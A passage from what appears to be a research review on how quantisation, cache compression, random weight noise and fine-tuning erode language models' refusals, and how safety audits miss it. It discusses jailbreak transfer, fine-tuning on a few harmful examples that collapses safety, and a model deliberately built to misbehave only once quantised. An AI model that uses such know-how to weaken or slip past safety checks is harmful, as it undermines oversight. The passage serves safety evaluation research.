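Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the proposal on a model with 421 million weights that picks one of several named options. When they rounded its weights, the slope c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 at every precision they fitted, from 8 bits down to 3, so the margins hardly shrank. But the offset fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, and the remaining noise grew from 0.14 to 2.47. The fitted line still predicted the flip rate to within 1.3 points, so Khan and Tiwari confirmed that a line works for rounding but disputed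 which part of it causes the damage.

Deleting layers made the line a poor predictor of flips. Removing the top eight gave a slope of 0.11, meaning the margins had shrunk to about a ninth of their original size. A line with that slope predicted flips on 11.6% of the items, but only 2.4% flipped. A model can lose most of its confidence and still make nearly all the same decisions, as long as the errors shrink too.

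Shewale and colleagues also observed shrinking margins in their reward models, mainly with the crudest rounding method. But a formula with shrinkage and an offset predicted new flips better than the plain one in only 17 of 30 cases, about what chance would give. *HiFA4* (2026) found that directly converting a model's attention calculations to 4 bits narrowed the gap between its top two answers, even on questions it still answered correctly. A model compressed this way would show no loss on those questions but would have less protection against a further change, such as fine-tuning.

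The measured effect of compression depends on the test prompts. Only 4% of the items resembling Khan and Tiwari's training data had margins below 1, compared with 59% of questions from public benchmarks. The same 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on those items and 21.4% on the benchmark questions. By analogy, a safety test made up of blatantly harmful requests that every model refuses firmly would understate how many borderline refusals a compressed copy loses.

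### The safety basin

The margin model describes one prompt at a time, while an older account describes the whole set of weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) treated each possible setting of a model's weights as a point in space and asked how far the weights can move from their original values before the model stops refusing harmful requests. They chose a random direction, scaled it so that moving a distance of 0.1 changes each layer by a tenth of its overall size, and tested the model at 20 steps each way along that line. At every step they sent the model 80 harmful requests and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a standard refusal phrase.

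In four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the attack success rate stayed near its original level when the weights changed slightly, then rose sharply under larger changes, a pattern the team describes as a step. They named the flat region the safety basin. Scores on mathematics, history and policy questions instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually as the weights moved further from them.

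To put a number on the basin, they proposed the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR) over distances from −0.5 to 0.5, leaving out points where the ASR is 100

The score is an average over three random directions. A high score means the altered models still refuse most requests. Because the formula leaves out the points where safety has completely failed, it measures how deep the basin is rather than how wide. A model that gave no harmful replies inside the basin and failed completely at its edge would score 100 even if the basin were very narrow.

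VISAGE was meant to measure differences in safety that tests of unmodified models miss. The four models fulfilled between 0.19% and 2.5% of 520 harmful requests before modification, so a standard test would barely separate them, but Peng and colleagues report clear differences in their VISAGE scores. They then fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples. After training on ten examples, Llama-2-7B-chat, with a VISAGE score of 85.3, fulfilled 85.2% of the requests, and Vicuna-7B, with a score of 73.3, fulfilled 89.2%. After 100 examples, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%.

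This is weak evidence that VISAGE predicts anything the baseline does not. VISAGE ranked the models correctly, but there were only two, both lost almost all their safety, and their original attack success rates of 0.2% and 2.5% would have given the same ranking. The VISAGE score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without one, an early Mistral model's score fell from 74.1 to 20.8.

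Outside the basin, some of the high ASR may come from nonsense, because a search for refusal phrases counts nonsense as successful harm. Peng and colleagues stopped at 0.5 because they found the models "completely broken" beyond it. They report that the models still wrote fluent text where the ASR was high, which is evidence that nonsense is not the full explanation. Fluent text can still be useless to someone seeking harmful help, as Maddula's tomato sauce recipe was.

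Jailbreaks gave the opposite result. Peng and colleagues tested prompts that others had optimised against the original models and found that small random changes to the weights often made them fail. The sample was tiny, with only six prompts for Llama-2, four of which worked on the original. The margin model may explain the result. A search that stops as soon as the model complies tends to find a prompt that pushes the model barely past the threshold for compliance, so a little noise can restore the refusal. The same effect may partly explain why Kaya's 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original.

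### Typical and worst-case directions

Flatness along random directions is weak evidence of flatness along the direction that fine-tuning will take. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved models' weights along random directions and, over the same total distance, along the most damaging direction they could find. Along random directions they found basins, regions where performance stays nearly constant. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave the safety score unchanged when the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Along the worst direction, every model lost all its measured abilities after a very short distance.

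Because a model has so many weights, its safety can survive random noise but fail under a deliberate change of the same size. Suppose safety depended on 100 directions in the weight space of a model with eight billion weights. A random change is spread almost evenly across all eight billion dimensions, so its component along those 100 directions is only about one nine-thousandth of its total length. A change aimed at those directions lies entirely along them.

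Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning lies between the extremes, at a point that depends on the training data. Qwen's official long-context version, which they treat as trained on data similar to the original's, moved in a direction that looked like the typical case. Training on the harmless Alpaca dataset produced a narrower and steeper drop. Ten training steps on harmful examples moved the model in a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. A test with random noise could not have predicted this collapse.

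Rounding errors are typically spread over all the weights, so quantisation looks more like the typical case, but the errors depend on the weights and are not truly random. Experiments that compare rounding error with matched random noise could test whether this difference matters.

Contrary to Peng and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found basins for knowledge, mathematics and coding as well, so a flat region followed by a collapse is not peculiar to safety. The safety basin was about as wide as the basin for basic ability in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral. If the two basins are equally wide, a copy whose weights have been moved in a random direction should still refuse harmful requests as long as it still works well. If the safety basin is narrower, the copy can stop refusing while still passing a capability check. The basins were wider in larger models and barely visible in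 a model with half a billion weights, which fits the result from reward models that small models are more easily disturbed.

### Sudden or gradual loss

Drawing on the work on basins, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that safety collapses abruptly when fine-tuning moves a model across the basin's boundary, with "minimal graceful degradation". On this view, a model could go through many small updates with no loss of safety, and a slightly larger one could then make it unsafe.

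The claim assumes that a boundary found with changes in random directions also applies to fine-tuning, that the boundary stays in place while the model trains, and that counting refusals is the right way to measure safety. Chen and colleagues' results cast doubt on the first assumption.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, reach a different conclusion by studying the path that fine-tuning takes. They measure safety as the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal replies, so the loss of safety is the drop in that average. If Δθ is the change in the weights, then for small changes:

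safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The Fisher information matrix, F, describes how strongly a small change to the weights in each direction affects the model's replies. Springer and colleagues assume that F is large in only a few directions. Under this assumption, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the distance the weights move along those directions.

They next assume that the training task has almost nothing to do with safety, so that the first updates avoid the sensitive directions. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

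Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

where g is the gradient of the training loss at the start and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The term −t g contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions. But the path curves, and if H g has a component along them, the model drifts that way by an amount proportional to t². Squaring that distance gives a safety loss that grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16, and a tenth of the time produces only one ten-thousandth of it. Springer and colleagues conclude that what looks like a sudden failure is really smooth growth that starts out too small to notice.

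The proof assumes that the original model already gives ideal replies with exactly the right probabilities, although the team says weaker conditions suffice. It also assumes training steps small enough to approximate a continuous path, and it covers only early training. The result is a lower bound, so safety may decline faster. If the training data directly oppose refusal, the first updates already point along the sensitive directions, and the loss grows with the square of time rather than the fourth power. Even a small initial overlap with those directions can hide the fourth-power growth at the very beginning. The proof also assumes smooth functions throughout, so it could not have produced a discontinuous drop in safety.

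Springer and colleagues' experiments support parts of the theory but do not test the fourth power. They confirmed in two small models that F is concentrated in a few directions. They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved along those directions. For full fine-tuning, this mostly separated the harmful datasets from the benign ones, though it missed one dataset. For LoRA, the separation was not clear. They did not measure the curvature term that produces the exponent, because calculating it for large models takes too much compute.

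The two accounts conflict largely because they use different measures. A log-probability can change gradually, while a reply at temperature 0 remains a refusal until the margin reaches zero and then becomes compliance. Chen and colleagues saw basins when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but a smooth surface when they used probabilities.

Even with right-or-wrong scoring, whether the refusal rate falls suddenly depends on how widely the margins are spread. Suppose two models refuse everything and have an average margin of 2. In one, the margins all lie between 1.9 and 2.1. In the other, they are spread evenly from 0 to 4. Fine-tuning lowers every margin by the same amount, which grows with the square of training time, as it would if margins moved in proportion to the drift along the sensitive directions. In the table, time 1 is when half the refusals are gone. This assumes that the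 fourth-power growth lasts that long.

| Training time | Drop in every margin | Refusals lost, margins bunched | Refusals lost, margins spread | Log-probability loss, relative to time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 0% | 40.5% | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 2.42 | 100% | 60.5% | 1.46 |
| 1.4 | 3.92 | 100% | 98% | 3.84 |

Damage grows along the same smooth curve in both models. The model with bunched margins passes every safety test until shortly before it fails completely. The other model declines steadily because its refusals flip at different times, though each one flips abruptly, and this gives its developer plenty of warning. With spread margins, the share of refusals lost grows with the square of time while the log-probability loss grows with the fourth power, so the exponent an experimenter finds depends on which of the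 two is measured.

The pattern in the table requires a shift common to all prompts. Independent noise centred on zero would not cause a complete collapse, even with bunched margins, because it never flips more than half of the decisions. The near-total failures outside the basin therefore suggest that heavy damage does more than add noise to each decision. Refusal may depend on mechanisms that have to stay intact, so that a badly damaged model stops refusing whatever the prompt.

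Chen and colleagues argue that the basins are more than a side effect of thresholds. Inside the basin, the altered models often structured their sentences differently and still reached the right answer. Many token choices must have changed, so the margin of a single token cannot fully explain why the result survived. Similarly, a model might no longer write "I can't help with that" but still refuse in other words, in which case a margin measured only on the opening words would wrongly predict a failure.

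In Bach and colleagues' experiments, safety seems to decline more gradually than their description of the boundary suggests. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen either at random or by how strongly each would change the weights. The ASR rose from 2.1% in the original model to 5.8% with moderate examples, 12.7% with random ones and 18.4% with the strongest ones, while the VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 65.5, 57.0 and 48.8. Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. These are separate training runs rather than successive points in one run, so a sudden drop in safety during training remains possible. But the models ended up with intermediate levels of safety, and the falling VISAGE scores show that fine-tuning changes the basin, so measurements of the region around the original model become less reliable as training proceeds.

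## Audits of quantised models

An audit gives a quantised copy and its original the same prompts and compares the results. Early audits were fairly reassuring. In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested compressed versions of Llama 2. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that Hong's team found that quantising a model generally did less harm than deleting some of its weights, and that copies with 4 or more bits were at least as fair as the originals. Later auditors have reported everything from slightly safer copies to copies that lost most of their refusals.

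Part of the difference comes from the method of compression. GGUF is a common file format for running models on personal computers. Its compression levels have names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that usually produce 4-bit copies, and both use sample text to work out which rounding errors would matter most. AWQ rescales the important weights so that rounding distorts them less. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error. Cache quantisation compresses only the data the model stores while it generates text, not its weights.

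### Copies that pass a quality check

Kadadekar ran the same tests on models in the GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ weight formats. Two Llama models, two Qwen models, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 were each tested at six or seven GGUF levels, and 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ brought the total to 51 combinations of model and format, six of which serve as baselines. The quality tests measured how closely replies matched reference answers in meaning (BERTScore) and wording (ROUGE-L), and how coherent the replies were. The safety tests used 468 prompts on harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

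Nine quantised copies met Kadadekar's definition of a "hidden danger", in which quality falls by no more than 2 points while the refusal rate falls by at least 10. Mistral-7B at Q2_K was a near-hidden danger, a category that allows quality to fall by up to 5 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
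| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near-hidden) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Nine copies were hidden dangers, meaning they lost safety but not quality. A developer who tests safety only when quality has dropped would release all nine. They were seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies but only two of the 34 compressed GGUF copies. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B aren't among the nine because they lost quality as well as safety, so a quality check would have caught them.

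The number of bits doesn't explain the gap between formats, because Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all use about 4 bits per weight. According to the automated judge, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points in each of the six Q4_K_M copies, and by as much as 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. But the formats also ran on different software, and programs can differ in details such as how they mark the start of a user's message. That alone could change how often a model refuses, and the audit doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the format.

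Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3* lists the same BERTScore gains for Llama-3.2-1B and attributes them to degenerate, repetitive output. The two largest losses of refusal may therefore come from badly damaged models whose damage happened to raise their quality scores. These losses are a good reason not to let quality scores replace a safety test, but they aren't evidence that a model can lose refusal while still working well. The Llama-3.2-3B copies are better evidence of that, since their refusal fell by 21 to 23 points while their quality scores stayed within a point of the baseline.

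Some of the smaller losses are uncertain too. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, describing a matrix with the same number of entries in each format, puts the smallest reliably detectable safety change at 18.3 points. Four of the nine losses are smaller than that. The Q3_K_S case also depends on how refusals are counted, because by the judge's labels no Q3_K_S copy changed by more than 8.2 points. For one copy of Mistral-7B, the judge's labels and a search for refusal phrases gave refusal rates 65 points apart. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies, agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and left all ten classifications unchanged. Kadadekar had no human labels to check either judge against.

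To test whether quality and safety rise and fall together, Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures across each model's compressed versions. For each of the 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. The correlation between BERTScore and refusal rate, for example, was positive in three models and negative in the other three.

These results do not support a general rule that copies which keep their quality also keep their refusals. They are weaker evidence that the relationship truly runs in opposite directions in different models, because each correlation rests on fewer than ten versions. If quality and safety were unrelated, the correlations for all six models would have the same sign only about one time in 32, so one would expect the mixed signs seen in nearly every pairing.

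### A warning sign in the wording of refusals

Kadadekar's dangerous copies tended to refuse in more varied words and at greater length than the originals. Kadadekar turned this into a screen called the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI). It tracks four features of a model's refusals: the share that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, the overall variety of openings, and the average length. The score is

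RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

where each φ is the size of the change in one feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each weight w reflects how strongly that feature went along with lost refusals. In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening's share fell by 34 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens, which contributed to a score of 0.43.

With a cut-off of 0.10, the screen flagged 22 of the 45 compressed copies for a direct safety test, including all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous ones. However, Kadadekar had chosen the features, weights and cut-off using those same 45 copies. Recalculating the weights with one copy left out at a time gave the same result, but the features and cut-off still came from the full set. Even without this problem, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The share of unique openings alone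 identified nine of the ten. The screen also saves little work, because it requires the copy's replies to harmful prompts, from which one can count refusals directly.

Four measurements from inside the models failed to separate the dangerous copies from the others. Kadadekar measured the model's uncertainty about its first token, the reliability of its confidence, and the direction in its activations that largely controls refusal. That direction barely changed in any copy. The fourth measurement was the rounding error in the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. It was 1.39 times that of other neurons, but the ratio was about the same in dangerous and harmless copies. The comparison included only 11 compressed copies, seven of them dangerous, so the tests could have missed anything but a very clear difference.

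### Compressing the cache

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested cache quantisation on eleven larger models, with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, and kept the weights at their original precision. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model refused. The last column gives the share of the original model's refusals that became compliance when the cache was quantised to 4 bits.

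| Model | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Refusals lost at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 10.0% | 19.4% | 20.2% | 90.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
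| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% | 95.2% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 91.5% | 88.5% | 74.6% | 16.9% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% | 15.2% |

At 8 bits, all eleven models stayed within 0.6 points of their original refusal rates. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate collapsed, while the other ten models stayed within 3.4 points of their original rates. At 3 bits, three more models had lost between 17 and 46 points, and at 2 bits every model had lost at least half of its original refusals. However, the models barely worked at 2 bits, as perplexity on ordinary text had risen about tenfold in the least affected model and by far more in the others.

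Llama-3.1-8B refused more harmful requests at 3 bits than before compression, with a larger rise on HarmBench, from 65.3% to 76.6%. But it also refused 30.4% of harmless requests, up from 7.6%, and its perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31. A tester who looked only at harmful requests might therefore wrongly conclude that compression had made the model safer. At 2 bits it refused 85.2% of harmless requests and fulfilled most of the harmful ones, so it had largely lost the ability to tell them apart.

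Results this strange could mean that the judge was mislabelling garbled replies. The team had two people label 200 replies without knowing which model or precision had produced them, and told them to count garbled text as a refusal. The judge's labels matched their final labels on 94% of the replies. Using the human labels also barely changed the estimated losses for 4-bit Qwen-2.5-7B and 2-bit Gemma-2-9B, so mislabelled garbled text is less likely to explain those losses.

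Mistral-7B's refusal rate stayed steady because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, as they did for Mixtral-8x7B. The original model refused 328 of 520 requests. With a 4-bit cache, it complied with 50 of those 328 but refused 44 that it had previously fulfilled, so total refusals fell by only six. The paper's abstract reports a 15.2% loss of refusals with a perplexity rise of just 3%. The 15.2% is accurate for the 328 requests, but across all 520 the model complied with only six more than before. With an 8-bit cache, it lost nine refusals and gained ten, so the 4-bit cache changed about five times as many decisions without clearly changing the overall rate.

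Yi-1.5-9B is a stronger example of safety falling faster than quality. At 3 bits, its refusal rate dropped by 17 points and its perplexity rose by a quarter, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at 2.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold at the same precision without any net loss of refusals, so perplexity is a poor predictor of which models will lose refusals.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* attributes the lost refusals to a few large numbers, which can ruin the precision of small ones by stretching the range that the available values have to cover. If the numbers in a 4-bit cache run from 0 to 30, the sixteen values are 2 apart, and every number below 1 becomes 0. A model that relies on those small numbers to decide whether to refuse then loses that information. Giving each group of 64 numbers its own spacing protects the groups without large numbers.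 This reduced the share of refusals that Gemma-2-9B lost at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%.

The same repair hardly helped Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits. Its weakness was in the first layers. Keeping the cache of the first two layers at full precision cut its loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used about 7% more cache memory. The collapse therefore came from a small part of one model under one rounding scheme, and it doesn't generalise to 4-bit caches. Using 8 bits doesn't guarantee safety either. One 8-bit format in ordinary serving software made the same model lose 30.3% of its refusals, compared with 0.2% under the 8-bit scheme in the table.

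The team also built a test to predict which repair a model needs. It compares how many refusals the model loses when all the numbers at its most sensitive layer share one spacing with how many it loses when each channel (a position in the stored vector) has its own spacing. The team reports that the test picked the right kind of repair for all nine of its main models. It predicted the size of the benefit less reliably. Separate spacings prevented 87.5% of the losses at DeepSeek-7B's most sensitive layer, but a method that uses finer spacings throughout the cache recovered only 22% of that model's lost refusals at 2 bits.

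### Other methods, languages and temperatures

No weight-compression method was consistently the safest when Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 1,067 difficult safety questions in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. At 4 bits, QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unquantised, was the safest method for Llama: 93.3% of replies were safe, compared with 93.1% from the original model. It was the least safe for Mistral, where the share fell from 84.8% to 76.4%. AWQ lowered the share by 3.6 points for Llama and 1.7 for Mistral. Using fewer bits didn't always make a model much less safe. AQLM, which replaces groups of weights with entries from a learned table, kept Llama almost as safe at 2 bits as AWQ did at 4.

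Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a version of Llama with its refusal behaviour deliberately removed, and 63.3% of its replies were safe. If we take that as the rate without safety training, the AWQ copy retained about 88% of the effect of safety training. The least safe 4-bit copy, made with QuIP#, retained about 71%.

Five language experts labelled some of the replies as safe, unsafe or erroneous, with the last category covering gibberish and repetition. Safe replies fell from 90.6% for the original Llama to 78.8% for a 2-bit QuIP# copy. Unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points and erroneous ones by 5.6, so nearly half of the drop in safe replies came from the model failing to give a usable answer.

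A larger version of the audit covers 66 quantised variants and adds methods that train the model further to adapt it to low precision. Kharinaev and colleagues found that models quantised with these methods could be especially unsafe, sometimes more so than uncensored models. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that all the techniques tested weakened safety, but that quantising a finished model without retraining did the most damage. The two audits therefore differ on which approach is riskier. The data used for the extra training can also affect safety, so comparing the approaches doesn't isolate the effect of precision.

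The measured effect of quantisation on safety also depends on the language of the prompts. Al Hakim and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. In English, three of the six AWQ and GPTQ copies gave more safe replies than their originals and three gave fewer. In Korean and Arabic, all six gave fewer. The safety score of the GPTQ copy of Qwen fell by 0.1 points in English, 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic, so an English-only audit would have found almost no change.

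The GPTQ copy of Llama had the largest drop in safe replies, from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic. But its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions also fell, from 76.5% to 34.7%, which suggests much broader damage. The judge labelled irrelevant and nonsensical replies separately, so fewer safe replies doesn't necessarily mean more harmful ones. The Qwen copy is clearer evidence that safety in other languages can be more fragile, because its multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

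*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tests whether quantisation and a high temperature worsen each other's effects on safety. It covers nine models, three precisions and six temperatures, with about 322,000 responses in total. In seven of the nine models, 4-bit AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

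Temperature affected individual decisions more than it affected average rates. For the most vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, although average attack success changed only modestly. Larsen found the lowest compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, but suspects this was because the models wrote less coherent replies.

Quantisation and temperature together mostly did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. The margin model predicts this for weak refusals but not for strong ones. Suppose each source adds independent noise with σ = 1, which gives a combined σ of about 1.4. A refusal with a margin of 0.5 flips 31% of the time under either source alone and 36% under both. A refusal with a margin of 2 flips 2.3% of the time under either source alone and 7.9% under both, which is more than the sum. An average dominated by weak refusals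 could fail to show this extra risk for strong refusals, and the risk matters more for a model that refuses firmly.

### Why audits disagree

Even a single copy can look safer on one benchmark and less safe on another. With a 4-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 88.5% on AdvBench's 520 requests but rose from 44.1% to 47.2% on HarmBench. On AdvBench, it stopped refusing 26 requests and started refusing eight others, a split too uneven to put down to chance. On HarmBench, it stopped refusing 16 and started refusing 26, which could be chance. The different starting rates may explain the pattern, since a model that already refuses nearly everything has few refusals to gain.

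The type of attack can also reverse an audit's result. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier work by Belkhiter and colleagues, who found that quantised models were better at resisting attacks developed on other models but more vulnerable to direct attacks. This fits Peng and colleagues' observation that small changes to a model's weights can stop a carefully optimised jailbreak from working. An auditor who uses old jailbreak prompts may therefore report that quantisation improves safety, while one who uses plain harmful requests may report the opposite.

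Some disagreements between audits come from scoring broken models. Al Hakim and colleagues used SmoothQuant to quantise Gemma-7B's weights and activations to 8 bits. The quantised model produced only invalid or irrelevant replies, but two automated classifiers scored its attack success rate at 100%. The team recognised the problem and left the model out of later comparisons. An audit without that check would have reported that quantisation had made the model completely unsafe.

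An audit can show that a particular copy of a model, run with particular software, became less safe on a particular set of prompts. Even if one format passes an audit, another with the same number of bits may be unsafe. Kaya notes that someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised. Without a comparison against random changes of the same size, an auditor can't tell whether quantisation is especially harmful to safety or whether any equally large change would do the same harm.

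## Experiments with random noise and matched rounding errors

Researchers can test whether rounding errors are especially harmful to refusal by changing a model's weights as much as rounding does, but in a different pattern. Every pattern should have about the same effect on refusal if only the size of the errors matters. If the pattern matters, two copies with equally large errors can behave differently, so a safety test of one does not reliably predict how the other behaves.

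### Refusal under random noise

Random noise alone can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025), Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open-weight models. Harmful output rose by up to 27%, but the models' step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact, so a test of reasoning could have missed the damage. Deeper safety training gave no extra protection.

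*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) increased the activation noise in ten chat models step by step and measured each model's response to 520 harmful requests. The attack success rate generally rose to a peak, then fell because badly damaged models wrote strings such as "####" instead of harmful help. Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled 56.7% of the requests at the peak, up from 1.3%, while its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 7.84 to 7.91.

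Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues' main example, did not keep its abilities so well. Its attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 69.2%, and although they report "almost no impact on utility", its perplexity nearly doubled, from 8.05 to 14.79. A real speed-up method, which sets the smallest activations to zero, gives clearer evidence for the same model. Zeroing a quarter of the activations left perplexity at 8.09 but raised the attack success rate to 28.9%. Zeroing 90% raised perplexity to 206 and brought the attack success rate back to almost zero, so a test of only the heaviest damage would have missed the dangerous range.

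The damage to safety depended on where the noise was added as well as how much was added. Zhang and colleagues found that noise in the first few layers caused most of the damage, while noise in later layers had almost no effect.

Noise can also make a model refuse more. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tested looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. Under moderate noise, some models trained to reason before answering skipped their reasoning and gave a one-line refusal. Noise four times as strong stopped one type of looped model from refusing, but its replies were broken or off-topic rather than harmful.

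Badkur and Dak added Gaussian noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its refusal and ordinary abilities. At one noise level, the model kept 82.2% of its original score for following instructions but only 45.1% of its score for arithmetic. Across random seeds, the standard deviation of refusal was 67.6% of its average, compared with less than 13% for the other abilities. This ratio exaggerates the spread if the average is small. It would mean a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points if the average refusal rate were 60%, but only 7 points if it were 10%. Still, refusal varied between seeds with the same amount of noise, so the amount alone did not determine how much the model refused.

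Badkur and Dak also found that the scoring method can hide damage. After they added heavy noise to one layer, the model kept 47.4% of its score on a knowledge test when scored by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. When it had to write its answer, it kept only 4.4%, because 93.1% of its replies contained no answer that the scoring software could find.

Liu and colleagues compared random noise with quantisation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks by 2.5 points, and their lightest weight noise lowered it by 2.9. But rounding raised the attack success rate on HarmBench by 10.3 points, while the noise raised it by only 4.0. Even at twice that noise level, which lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, the attack success rate rose by only 6.0 points. Anyone who used the noise to estimate the risk of quantising this model would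 have underestimated it.

Under heavy damage, the size of the increase depended on which classifier judged the replies. With the strongest activation noise, Llama Guard labelled 62.7% of replies unsafe, while HarmBench's own classifier counted 23.3% as successful attacks, slightly fewer than at the previous noise level. Many of the extra "unsafe" replies may therefore have been useless to an attacker. Kaya also points out that Liu and colleagues did not match the size of their noise to a real rounding error.

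### Two shifts in opposite directions

Before matching the sizes of the errors, Kaya had to find a reliable change in refusal for the experiment to explain. The study compared the original Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their 4-bit copies in two settings. In the "forced start", Kaya gave each model one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether it would continue. A version of the same model with its refusal behaviour removed had produced these tokens. In the "free start", the model received jailbreak prompts and wrote its own opening. Kaya used 200 of these prompts for exploration and kept another 400 for the final test.

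Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, although the dated records are in a private repository rather than a public registry. Kaya used an 8-bit copy of each model as the null. The original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B each produced identical text when run twice on the same prompts. The 8-bit copies reproduced the original's text in only 7% to 35% of forced-start replies, depending on the model, but the rate of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 points. Churn was about twice as high at 4 bits as at 8 bits.

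In the forced start, the share of harmful replies changed significantly only for Qwen2.5-3B. By the automated judge's labels, it rose from 18.0% for the original to 24.2% for the 4-bit copy, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). The 4-bit copy alone gave a harmful reply on 68 prompts, and the original alone did on 33. The share did not change for Llama-3.2-3B and fell by 1.6 points for Qwen3-4B.

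Kaya then labelled 400 pairs of replies without knowing which version had written which. These labels gave a much larger shift for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4). One likely reason is that Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens, and many started to comply just before the cut. The judge tended to count harm only if the harmful content was already there, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it.

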